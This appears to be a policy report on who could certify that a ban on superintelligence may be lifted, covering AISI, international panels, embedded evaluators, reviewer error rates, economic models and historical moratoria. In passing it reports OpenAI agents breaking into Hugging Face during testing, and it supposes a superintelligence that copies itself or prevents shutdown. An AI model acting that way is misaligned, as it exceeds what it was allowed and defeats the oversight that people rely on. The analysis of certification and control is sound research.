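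AISI's independence is also imperfect. It leads a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund pays for research, not for favourable test results, but AISI might one day have to judge methods it had funded jointly with the companies applying to use them. It might also have to judge its own methods, since Buhl and colleagues developed their debate safety case there. It would help to bar anyone who invented or funded a method from certifying it.

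The AI Security Institute (AISI) is close to ministers as well as companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the institute's website. This gives the institute influence, but a government that had promised growth from AI might not welcome a refusal to certify from its own adviser.

Members of Parliament have had some trouble holding AISI to account. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament's website, a committee complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI then offered a date when members would be away. In another letter published there, a committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident, and expressed concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role.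 A certifier's staff would know how to get an application approved, so it would be reasonable to bar them from working for developers for several years after they leave.

AISI's American counterpart, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A federal office would find it hard to refuse an American company permission under a president with those views.

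Chinese officials are also unlikely to accept the American centre's word that an American superintelligence is safe. The centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business. In 2025 the centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The results may have been right, but the commerce secretary presented them as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

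Britain might persuade them a little more easily because it has less to gain from an American company's success. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. But Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States and is home to Google DeepMind, and AISI cannot publish all its results because some contain sensitive material. It would be more convincing if American, Chinese and British institutes tested the same system separately and exchanged findings only after each had committed to an answer.

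### International scientific panels

Scientists from many countries could give a verdict that no single government controls. The International AI Safety Report has both American and Chinese contributors, but it gives no joint verdict. It also relies mainly on published work, and its contributors don't run a laboratory that could test an unreleased model.

The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. Its main product is an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could describe the evidence for a safety method but not recommend that governments lift a ban.

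These rules make the panel fairly independent and fairly weak. It covers all of AI's effects outside the military, so only a few members can be specialists in alignment. The United States was one of only two countries that voted against appointing its members, and would probably not feel bound by its findings.

An international panel would be more useful if it could draw on national institutes' access to the models. The institutes could run the tests, and the panel could choose the questions, examine the full results in a secure room, and publish a judgement. China could then rely on scientists it had helped to choose, who had seen the same evidence as an American institute, instead of having to trust the institute itself. The main obstacle is that developers and governments would have to show their secrets to citizens of rival states. They might agree to reveal test results but not the model's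 weights, in which case the panel could check the analysis but not repeat the tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have the best access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and METR researchers have since spent weeks there. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI also allows at least some form of embedded evaluators. People who can read internal messages and talk to staff may notice problems that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as a safeguard that everyone wrongly believes is switched on.

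The arrangement's weakness is that the company sets the terms. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's November report on the company's research and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. METR published the report, without the data that Anthropic had removed, about two weeks before Anthropic planned to go public, seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

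None of this shows that METR changed its conclusions to please Anthropic, and METR had questioned the company's methodology only weeks earlier. Anthropic may also have had a good reason for the redactions. But a certifier has to convince even very suspicious people, and they cannot tell whether a redaction is justified.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to improve the incentives. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

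Governments could do the same for AI by charging every developer a fee and deciding who evaluates it. This would work less well than in Gujarat because only a few organisations have the necessary skills, and many of their staff know one another and the people they evaluate. Rechecking would also be harder, because a second auditor can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument measures a model's true alignment.

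Embedded evaluators can't stop a training run. On the day AISI's letter appeared, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Anthropic made that decision itself and could have chosen to continue. Under a ban, evaluators' reports might be a certifier's best evidence, but another body would have to act on them.

### A department's advisers and a treaty council

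The expert advisory board in the Sanders-Casar bill would at least be inside the department that approves advanced systems. But the secretary could ignore its advice, and a president could choose a secretary likely to do so. The board would also have no role in lifting the permanent ban on superintelligence. Other governments would see it as an American body judging American companies.

A council led by the United States and China, as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, would have the opposite strengths. It could refuse permission, and its inspectors could check data centres in both countries. If both governments approved a system, each would know that its main rival had seen the evidence and was satisfied.

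The two governments' agreement is strong evidence only if they are judging whether the system is safe. They might instead agree to build superintelligence because a third country was catching up, or because they had found a way to share the profits. Finke's proposal avoids some of this problem by giving the judgement to a new organisation, though somebody would still have to appoint its members. A treaty could leave the final vote with the two governments but forbid them to hold it until an international scientific panel had reported that the evidence met a published standard.

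### Why half of the approvals could be wrong

Even an expert and honest certifier will make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 100 claims to have solved alignment, and ten of them are sound. Reviewers pass 90% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones, which would be impressive in such a difficult field. They would then pass nine sound claims and nine unsound ones, so only half of the claims that passed would be sound.

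How often an approval is right depends heavily on what share of the claims are sound. If only one in 100 is sound, and reviewers judge 90% of both sound and unsound claims correctly, then out of 1,000 claims they will approve nine sound ones and 99 unsound ones, so about one approval in 12 will be right. A share this low may be closer to the truth for early claims about superintelligence, since any developer who could make a weak claim look strong would gain from doing so under a ban.

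A certifier should focus mostly on catching unsound claims, even if it then rejects a few more sound ones. If reviewers learned to pass every sound claim but still passed 10% of unsound ones, an approved claim would be sound 53% of the time (10 of 19). If they instead passed only 80% of sound claims and 2% of unsound ones, an approved claim would be sound 82% of the time (8 of 9.8).

Developers could make the problem worse by choosing their reviewers. Suppose a company can show its claim to five independent reviewers and submit whichever report is favourable. An unsound claim then has a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), and almost every sound claim passes. Of the original 100 claims, about ten sound and 37 unsound ones would pass, so only 21% of approvals would be right. Assigning reviewers, as Duflo and colleagues did, prevents this.

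### Reducing the errors

The obvious remedy is to require several independent reviews. If a claim must pass two, about 8.1 of the ten sound claims and 0.9 of the 90 unsound ones get through, so an approval is right 90% of the time. With three reviews, an approval is right nearly 99% of the time, but 27% of sound claims are rejected, so some developers who had solved the problem would have to try again.

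These figures assume reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the second reviewer learned from the same papers as the first and passes half of the unsound claims the first missed. Then 4.5 unsound claims pass both reviews, and an approval is right only 64% of the time. A certifier should look for reviewers with different methods and opposing interests, such as an interpretability team, a group that attacks models, and scientists from a country that prefers to keep the ban.

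Another remedy is to give an adversarial panel the developer's evidence and pay it a large reward for any serious fault it can demonstrate. Its members would then have a reason to keep looking after an ordinary reviewer had lost interest. They might also raise weak objections in the hope of payment, so a separate group would have to judge the faults they reported. If the panel found nothing, that result would be informative only if the certifier knew how often such panels find the faults that exist.

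The certifier could test its reviewers by slipping in some deliberately flawed claims, much as the organisers of auditing games plant flaws in models, and counting how many the reviewers pass. Nobody knows whether reviewers of alignment research would pass 10% of unsound claims or 60%. The test would probably underestimate their error rate, because an invented flaw may be easier to spot than an honest mistake that the whole field shares. Even so, a high failure rate would be a good reason not to approve anything yet.

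A certifier could also make its approval temporary. A licence might allow one training run in a single secure facility, expire after six months and lapse at once if the developer broke a condition. Mistakes would do less damage, as long as somebody noticed them in time. But a government cannot withdraw a system that has copied itself elsewhere, or a training method that competitors have learned. Training can also do harm before a system is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Temporary approval is therefore most useful for early, contained steps, and gives little protection against a superintelligence that can prevent people from switching it off.

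### Could AI systems help?

Reviewers may need help because there is so much work to check. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's letter reports that the average OpenAI researcher now manages nearly six eight-hour days of AI agents' work each day. If properly checking each of those eight-hour days took two hours, the researcher would need about 12 hours a day for checking alone. De Zoete and Burnikell warn that companies may hand this checking to other AI systems, and that anything those systems miss could affect later generations of models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* adds that faster progress could outpace work on measuring risks and testing safeguards.

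A default ban would ease the pressure on the certifier, since a developer would have to wait for the review to finish. But the certifier would still have just as much evidence to review. A safety case for a superintelligence might include millions of experiments that AI systems had designed, run and interpreted.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* offers some evidence on how well AI systems review research. It describes an experiment in which two AI agents each spent up to six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had used AI tools to review their drafts, and these tools raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers but were more lenient. On one paper, the agent's own reviewer mostly recommended a "weak reject" for work that the human reviewers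 rejected outright. Another tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports.

Two papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern suggests how to divide the work between AI systems and people. A person can often confirm a flaw that an AI system points out, even one the person would never have found alone, but has nothing to confirm when the system reports no flaws. A certifier could therefore let AI reviewers raise objections but not grant approval. It should also use models from several developers, preferably in rival countries, because a model may overlook a fault that it shares with the system under review. Formal proofs are an exception, since a simple program can check them whichever system wrote them.

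### Should scientists decide or advise?

British ministers have wanted AISI's scientists to stay out of politics. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* in February 2025, Kyle said the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". Burnham likewise said that elected governments must shape the future of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, though he also wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks. OpenAI accepts part of this, arguing in September 2026 that any decision to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", according to Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*.

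There is a good argument for leaving the final decision to elected bodies. Suppose all the experts agree that a system has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several major diseases. Research can't settle whether the potential cures are worth the risk. A cancer patient and a healthy 20-year-old might reasonably disagree, and a scientist's preference deserves no more weight than theirs.

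But politicians should not decide what the evidence shows. A government eager to lift the ban would be tempted to announce a scientific consensus that did not exist. If scientists had only an advisory role, the government could lift the ban over their objections, much as governments on the International Whaling Commission have set aside their scientists' advice.

The Statement's two conditions suggest a way to divide the work. An elected legislature would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and which kinds of evidence count. A scientific body would then judge whether a particular system met that standard. The ban would stay unless the body found that it did, and even then the legislature or the voters could refuse to lift it. Politicians could not make the safety finding themselves.

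Critics could fairly object that this gives unelected experts a veto over a technology that might save millions of lives. A few of the experts might never be satisfied, or might oppose superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety. The body should therefore have to publish its reasons and say what further evidence would change its mind, and its members should serve fixed terms. The legislature might also keep the right to overrule the body, perhaps by a two-thirds vote held twice, two years apart. That delay would protect the ban from a brief panic or a single election, but less so from a company that could afford to lobby for the whole two years.

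## Economic models of a very high bar

Repeated reviews, adversarial panels and long delays would make permission harder to get. If developers conclude that no evidence will be enough, they may stop paying for alignment research, and the ban would continue because nobody was trying to meet its conditions. Economists have studied a similar problem in drug approval, where a company pays for the trials and a regulator decides how much evidence to require.

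### Why a firm gives up

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and earns a fixed reward if a regulator approves its product. Both sides see the results as they arrive. The regulator approves once it is confident enough that the product is good, and the firm quits once its chance of approval no longer justifies the cost of more research. A higher standard makes the firm quit earlier, because it has to pay for more research to earn the same reward.

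The firm's expected profit is

*u* = Ψ*v* − (1 − ψ − Ψ)*c*/*r*

where *v* is the value of approval, *c* the yearly cost of research and *r* the discount rate. Ψ is today's value of a dollar that the firm will receive if it wins approval, and ψ is today's value of a dollar that it will receive if it quits. Research that went on forever would cost *c*/*r* in today's money, and the part in brackets is the share of that cost the firm pays before it stops. A higher standard lowers Ψ, because approval becomes less likely and comes later.

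The following numbers are only an illustration and come from none of these papers. Suppose alignment research costs a firm $1 billion a year, the end of the ban would be worth $20 billion to it, and its discount rate is 10%. It is certain to meet the bar after *b* years of research. Then Ψ is e^(−0.1*b*) and ψ is zero, so the research pays as long as

20e^(−0.1*b*) > 10(1 − e^(−0.1*b*))

This is true while e^(−0.1*b*) is above one third, so for bars of up to about 11 years. Within that range, a higher bar produces more research, because the firm pays for an extra year of work for every year the certifier adds. If the bar takes 12 years to reach, the firm does no research.

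The limit depends on what the firm expects to gain:

| Assumption | Longest bar worth pursuing |
|---|---|
| Original example | 11 years |
| Only an even chance that the public will agree | 7 years |
| The firm pays the whole cost but gets a quarter of the gain | 4 years |
| Both of these problems | 2 years |
| The end of the ban is worth $1 trillion | 46 years |

The last row matters because permission to build superintelligence might well be worth trillions, and a patient firm could then rationally work towards a bar decades away. But a reward 50 times as large only about quadruples the limit.

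The firm must also be fairly sure that it can't meet the bar before it gives up. Suppose the certifier will either be satisfied after five years of research or never be satisfied, and the firm doesn't know which. It should still try for five years if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that this will be enough.

The second row shows the problem with leaving the public's decision until the end, when the firm has already spent its money. If a government asked voters beforehand how much risk they would accept, firms would know whether the research was worth starting. Voters could still change their minds, but the investment would be less of a gamble.

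### Regulators who can always ask for more

A regulator that does not pay for research is tempted to keep asking for more of it. Firms expect this and quit earlier. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the regulator commits at the start to a somewhat more lenient standard than it would otherwise demand. The Statement on Superintelligence makes no such commitment, so developers have no assurance that whoever judges their evidence will ever stop asking for another study. Even a strict written standard could encourage more research if it were easier to meet than the one developers feared.

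Even a lenient regulator should require at least 99.9% confidence (1,000/1,001) before approving if a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good. If firms would quit before reaching that level, no sensible standard would keep them researching. Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive, society can gain by giving the firm more control over the process. That is plausible for drugs, where a mistake has limited effects, but it would be a poor guide to a technology that might cause human extinction.

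*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) models a regulator that can change its approval standard as results come in. Under the best rule, the regulator keeps the standard fixed until the results are so disappointing that the firm is about to quit. It then lowers the standard just enough to keep the firm working, and never raises it again. If the evidence becomes bad enough, the regulator lets the firm quit. As a result, approvals after long research are more often mistakes.

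This would be a terrible way to lift a ban on superintelligence, because the developer with the worst results would face the lowest bar. Political pressure could have a similar effect if developers had spent 20 years and a great deal of money without success. McClellan's regulator has to offer leniency because it cannot pay the firm, but a government could keep the research going by funding it, without lowering the bar.

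McClellan's model also includes a fast track for firms that know more about their product than the regulator does. A firm that says it is confident starts with a lower standard, but the standard jumps if its results fall to a certain level, so a firm with private doubts would rather stay off the fast track. This depends on firms judging their own products well, and an overconfident AI developer would choose the fast track in good faith.

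McClellan notes that if the regulator never makes a decision, the firm quits immediately. The permanent bans in the American and British bills are close to this case because they offer developers no evidence-based way to get permission. A firm could still hope for repeal, but that gives it a reason to lobby legislators and only an indirect reason to do research.

### Keeping bad claims out

A high bar can also discourage companies from testing bad products. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov points out that a company will run a trial only if its chance of approval is greater than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. A regulator can therefore deter bad products by keeping their chance of passing below that ratio. In the lecture *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), he puts the average cost of a final-stage drug trial at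 $119.2 million and the value of approval at about $802 million, a ratio of 14.9%. A company that knew its drug was useless would not pay for a trial if its chance of passing were lower than that. For the best-selling tenth of drugs, the figure is 2.7%, because their sales are 5.5 times as high.

Lifting a ban on superintelligence would need a much stricter test. If preparing a claim cost $1 billion and permission was worth $1 trillion, the certifier would have to pass fewer than one in 1,000 unsound claims to deter developers from making them. A certifier who passed 10% of unsound claims would attract them from every developer who valued permission at more than ten times the cost of applying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) says that looser standards in drug regulation lead companies to run more trials of less promising products. Lowering the bar could therefore reduce the share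 of submitted claims that are sound, as well as the certifier's ability to recognise them.

In Tetenov's simplest model, once the test is strict enough to deter companies from submitting bad products, making it stricter only causes the regulator to reject more good ones. But this assumes that companies know how good their products are. An AI developer might believe in a method with a hidden flaw, which is a reason to set the bar higher than deterrence alone requires.

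Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count it as a regulatory error when a good product is never submitted, just as when one is rejected. They found that the usual 5% threshold fits median revenues in three major drug categories reasonably well. Drugs for rare diseases earn less, so companies may not test even promising ones. A certifier could easily overlook this kind of error, because it would have no record of research that developers never started.

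### Sharing the gain

If a government lifts a ban on superintelligence, every developer may benefit, including those that paid for none of the research, whereas drug approval lets the company that tested the drug start selling it.

Suppose four firms would each gain $5 billion if the ban were lifted. A firm paying for all the research alone would do so only if the bar took at most about four years to reach, as in the table. Splitting the cost equally would raise that limit to 11 years, but each firm would gain more if the other three paid. All four might therefore wait for the others to pay, even if the bar would take only six years to reach. California's and Wisconsin's bans on new nuclear plants gave utilities a similar reason to wait, because none of them could solve the problem of nuclear waste alone.

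A government could instead give permission only to the developer that met the bar. The developer would get the whole gain, but it would also get a monopoly on superintelligence and a strong reason to keep its safety method secret. As a compromise, the government could require the developer to publish the method and let it charge competitors for using it, as with a patent. Other scientists could then check the method, which they would have to do anyway before reaching a consensus on it.

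### Other reasons to do the research

The claim that a high bar ends alignment research assumes that firms do this research mainly to get permission. No firm currently needs permission to build superintelligence, yet several pay for alignment research. A ban would remove one of their reasons, since a firm that cannot build a superintelligence has no immediate use for a method of aligning one, but it would leave several others.

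Governments and charities would still have reason to fund alignment research, because they don't need to earn a profit and might want the problem solved in case the ban failed. Many researchers also care about the work itself. For example, the mathematician Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture and turned down the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered for it. However, most alignment experiments need more computing power than researchers can afford on their own.

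Customers give AI companies a commercial reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that use AI and bear some of the costs when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition among those businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The paper's model doesn't show how much the businesses would pay to protect anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms fall on third parties, and that a company which delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Customers are therefore likely to pay for reliable AI office assistants, but much less likely to pay for research on whether a superintelligence would seize power.

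A high bar may also shift a firm's spending away from research. Suppose the firm in the original example could lobby for three years at $1 billion a year and have a 30% chance of getting the ban repealed. Its expected profit would be about $1.9 billion. If it could afford only one of the two, it would choose lobbying over research if the bar took more than about nine years to reach, even though research would remain profitable up to 11 years. The firm could also spend money on winning over the certifier. Limits on lobbying and on contact with the certifier would therefore both protect the decision and make research the more attractive way to end the ban.

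### The dispute over pauses

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI development. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment researchers make progress by trying methods on real models and seeing what goes wrong. She described the years before large language models as an earlier pause, during which alignment research went badly because researchers had little to test. She also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries and let chip production continue. Developers would have far more computing power when the pause ended, and capabilities might jump.

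In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett worried instead that a pause could last indefinitely and deprive people of great benefits from AI. He argued that enforcing it might require intrusive worldwide controls. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts replied that regulation has sometimes stopped progress in one industry while the rest of society carried on, so a lasting ban need not lead to dystopia.

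Belrose is right that researchers need models to experiment on, but her comparison with earlier years is weak. A ban today would leave researchers with models far more capable than anything they had in 2015, and most of the published experiments on auditing and oversight use models that already exist. Her argument is much stronger for faults that appear only in more capable systems. The jump in capabilities is mainly a danger of a pause with a fixed end date. A default ban has no such date, which makes Barnett's objection more serious.

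The harm from an indefinite ban depends on whether governments can enforce it. If they can, a bar that nobody reaches deprives people of the benefits of superintelligence but doesn't cause a catastrophe. If enforcement gets harder as algorithms improve, as Scher and colleagues expect, every year without alignment research leaves the world less prepared for the day the ban fails.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why a pause doesn't always help. In its model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Each month that a model is in use adds some danger, and so does each step to a stronger model. If the laboratory only serves customers during a pause, it postpones those steps but adds months of use, so the total danger rises. Safety research during the pause, however, makes every later model safer.

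Gan's main scenario combines a limit on monthly risk with a deadline based on how soon a rival would catch up. Without protection, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, this would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The laboratory can therefore keep to both the limit and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30).

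Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan takes his figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they mainly show what the answer depends on. At the lowest productivity for which his proposed plan works, he puts the chance of catastrophe at 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. This is a large improvement, but few scientists would call an 8% chance of catastrophe safe.

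The model also helps assess Belrose's worry about a jump in capabilities. Whether the computing power gained during a pause helps or harms depends on the rules that apply when the pause ends. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples each year, so after a one-year pause a laboratory could repeat its original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. But if no rules remained, it could put the extra power into capability research and advance faster than before.

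Rivals may not wait long enough for alignment research to meet a very high bar. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a scenario with an 18-month takeoff, in which a leader that pauses alone to do safety research has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. If both sides plan a 36-month pause with matched safety research, the pause can be sustained until about month 25. Both periods are far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment might need, so a long ban would also need inspections and penalties.

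### Whether a ban would block alignment research

A ban on capability research would block some alignment research, and how much would depend on how legislators defined capability. Researchers could continue to examine existing models, run auditing games and work on proofs. They could not test methods on more powerful systems unless the law made an exception.

New training methods are the hardest case because the same method can make a model both safer and more useful. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, to make AI systems do what people want. The method also helped turn language models into successful commercial products. A law against research that makes AI more capable might have prohibited its development. Scher and colleagues want to restrict only research that advances superintelligence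 or weakens verification, but they accept that the restrictions may have to expand.

Researchers may also avoid legal work if they are unsure whether it is allowed, especially where a mistake could send them to prison. A regulator could reduce this problem by ruling on proposed experiments in advance and within a fixed time, such as 30 days. A ban could also help alignment research by freeing people and computing power now used to make models more capable. Gan's results suggest that this benefit could be large, but only if somebody pays to redirect those people and that computing power to alignment.

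### When governments would prefer a moratorium

Governments also need a reason to keep a ban in place while the research continues. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest can be reason enough. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement.

In one model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and keeps control of its superintelligence, and less, perhaps nothing, if the other state does. If superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*. Racing increases a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control, while a state that pauses takes no such risk.

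The model has four possible outcomes. Both states may pause, or both may race. In the third, each state is willing to pause only if the other does, so whether they pause depends on trust. In the fourth, the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Their formulas then imply that both states race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each prefers to do what the other does. If the loser still gets 30% of the benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

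Most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning a technological race is good. A government that believed the 15% figure should therefore pause without waiting for anyone else. Governments haven't paused, which suggests that they think the risk is much lower or that they aren't acting like the rational states in the model. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing polls, expert statements and new safety institutes. But much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and it reveals little about the views of China's leaders.

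Progress in alignment could weaken a moratorium. If researchers reduced the risk of racing from 15% to 5%, the cost above which a mutual pause is stable would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9 times the value of winning. States might then start racing after a partial success, long before anyone had met the condition for lifting the ban.

The model is also limited as a guide to a ban because a state that pauses can still win the race safely. "Pausing" therefore resembles slow, careful development more than a prohibition. Under a real ban, neither state would win while the ban lasted, and both would give up the benefits. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real states would make a series of decisions instead of one, and that elections encourage governments to think short-term.

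### Paying for research without lowering the bar

Governments can make a high bar worth trying to meet by reducing the cost of research or increasing the reward. Tetenov mentions the Orphan Drug Act, a 1983 American law that did both for drugs that treat rare diseases. It gave companies tax credits for clinical trials and a period in which competitors could not sell the same drug for the same disease.

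Paying part of the reward earlier can help even if the total stays the same. In the original example, a firm would not pursue a bar that took 15 years to reach. If it received the same $20 billion in three equal payments after 5, 10 and 15 years, it would be barely willing to start, and willing to continue at each stage. The final bar would be as high as before.

Under staged lifting, these rewards would be permissions to build and sell somewhat stronger systems. *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022) studies a related arrangement for other products, which combines approval before use with later withdrawal and legal liability. Like a temporary licence, this arrangement suits only the early stages, so the last stage would still need the full evidence beforehand.

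Cash prizes avoid the risk of allowing stronger systems too early. Governments could follow the Clay Institute and offer one for each problem on the kind of list Finke describes. Universities and small groups could then benefit even if they don't want to build superintelligence. But somebody must define each problem in advance, which is difficult for the obscure problems that worry Wei Dai. Governments could reserve part of the money for important results that nobody had thought to ask for.

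A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation formally committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if manufacturers met a set standard. Governments could promise to buy an auditing tool that missed fewer than 1% of planted faults in new tests, compared with 42% for the best tool in *AuditBench*. Purchase commitments suit tools that are useful now better than methods needed only for superintelligence, because nobody could test whether those methods worked before paying for them.

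Levies address free-riding because every developer has to contribute. A proposal from the AI Futures Project, which Gan analyses, would require companies to spend at least 25% of their computing power on published safety research and 70% on serving customers. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, compared with the 50% that Gan assumes companies use without regulation. The regulator would have to stop companies from relabelling capability research as safety work. It could instead collect money and let an independent body choose the projects, but the researchers would then need a legal right to access the companies' models.

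Public funding can also make it worthwhile for a firm to pursue a distant bar. In the original example, if a government paid for the first five years of a 15-year programme and published the results, it would be worthwhile for a firm to fund the remaining ten. Firms that expected this help might delay their own research until it came, so the government would have to commit to the amount and date in advance.

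## Past bans that had conditions for lifting

Scientists and governments have banned risky activities before and set conditions for lifting the bans. Six such bans began between 1974 and 2015. Scientists met the conditions for some of them, but for others nobody could agree on how to judge whether the conditions had been met, or politicians ended the ban first.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Most of them used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an engineered strain that escaped might spread among people. On 26 July 1974, eleven scientists published an open letter about this risk in *Science*, titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins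 or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, into bacteria.

The deferral was to last until scientists had either "better evaluated" the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. This condition was much easier to meet than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because researchers with good containment could resume work even if they still did not know how dangerous the molecules were. Berg and colleagues admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile research.

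Scientists themselves judged whether the condition for lifting the moratorium on recombinant DNA research had been met. About 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and decided to let the research resume under strict rules. The decision was not unanimous. Every laboratory had observed the moratorium until then, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

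*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts that the participants agreed containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into guidelines in July 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A spill of a trillion bacteria would still leave about 10,000 survivors, so scientists combined the two kinds of containment.

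Most research on the hazards came after the moratorium ended. In the late 1970s, a team at NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a maximum-security laboratory, then gave the bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979 onwards because of such results and several years without accidents.

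The main weakness of this process was that the scientists who wanted to do the research also decided whether it was safe. NIH both wrote the rules and paid for most of the work. However, in July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, paused the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of mostly lay residents to study them. After months of hearings, the panel recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council adopted its advice the next month. The panel was a small-scale version of the informed public buy-in that the Statement requires.

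### Heritable gene editing

Editing an embryo's genes also changes the genes of any descendants. In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington on the subject. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies), called any clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

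These conditions are very similar to the Statement's, but they apply to one proposed use at a time, so society could accept editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease and still reject editing for height. According to a passage quoted in *Human Germline Gene Editing Holds Great Promise, Dire Possibilities*, the organisers found that no proposed use met their criteria and wanted the question revisited regularly.

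The summit did not appoint anyone to certify that its conditions had been met, or explain how to measure societal consensus. It also had no legal power, so each country continued to apply its own rules. The US Congress went further that same month and forbade the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for such trials. It has repeatedly renewed this restriction.

Researchers could still edit embryos that they did not intend to implant. In 2017, a team in Oregon reported repairing a gene that causes heart disease, though other scientists questioned its interpretation. In 2020, another team found that editing sometimes made embryos lose a whole chromosome. The permitted research therefore revealed a serious danger without any child being born from the embryos studied.

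In November 2018, just before the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had bypassed both conditions, and the other scientists who knew of his plans had not stopped him. A third child with edited genes was born later. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

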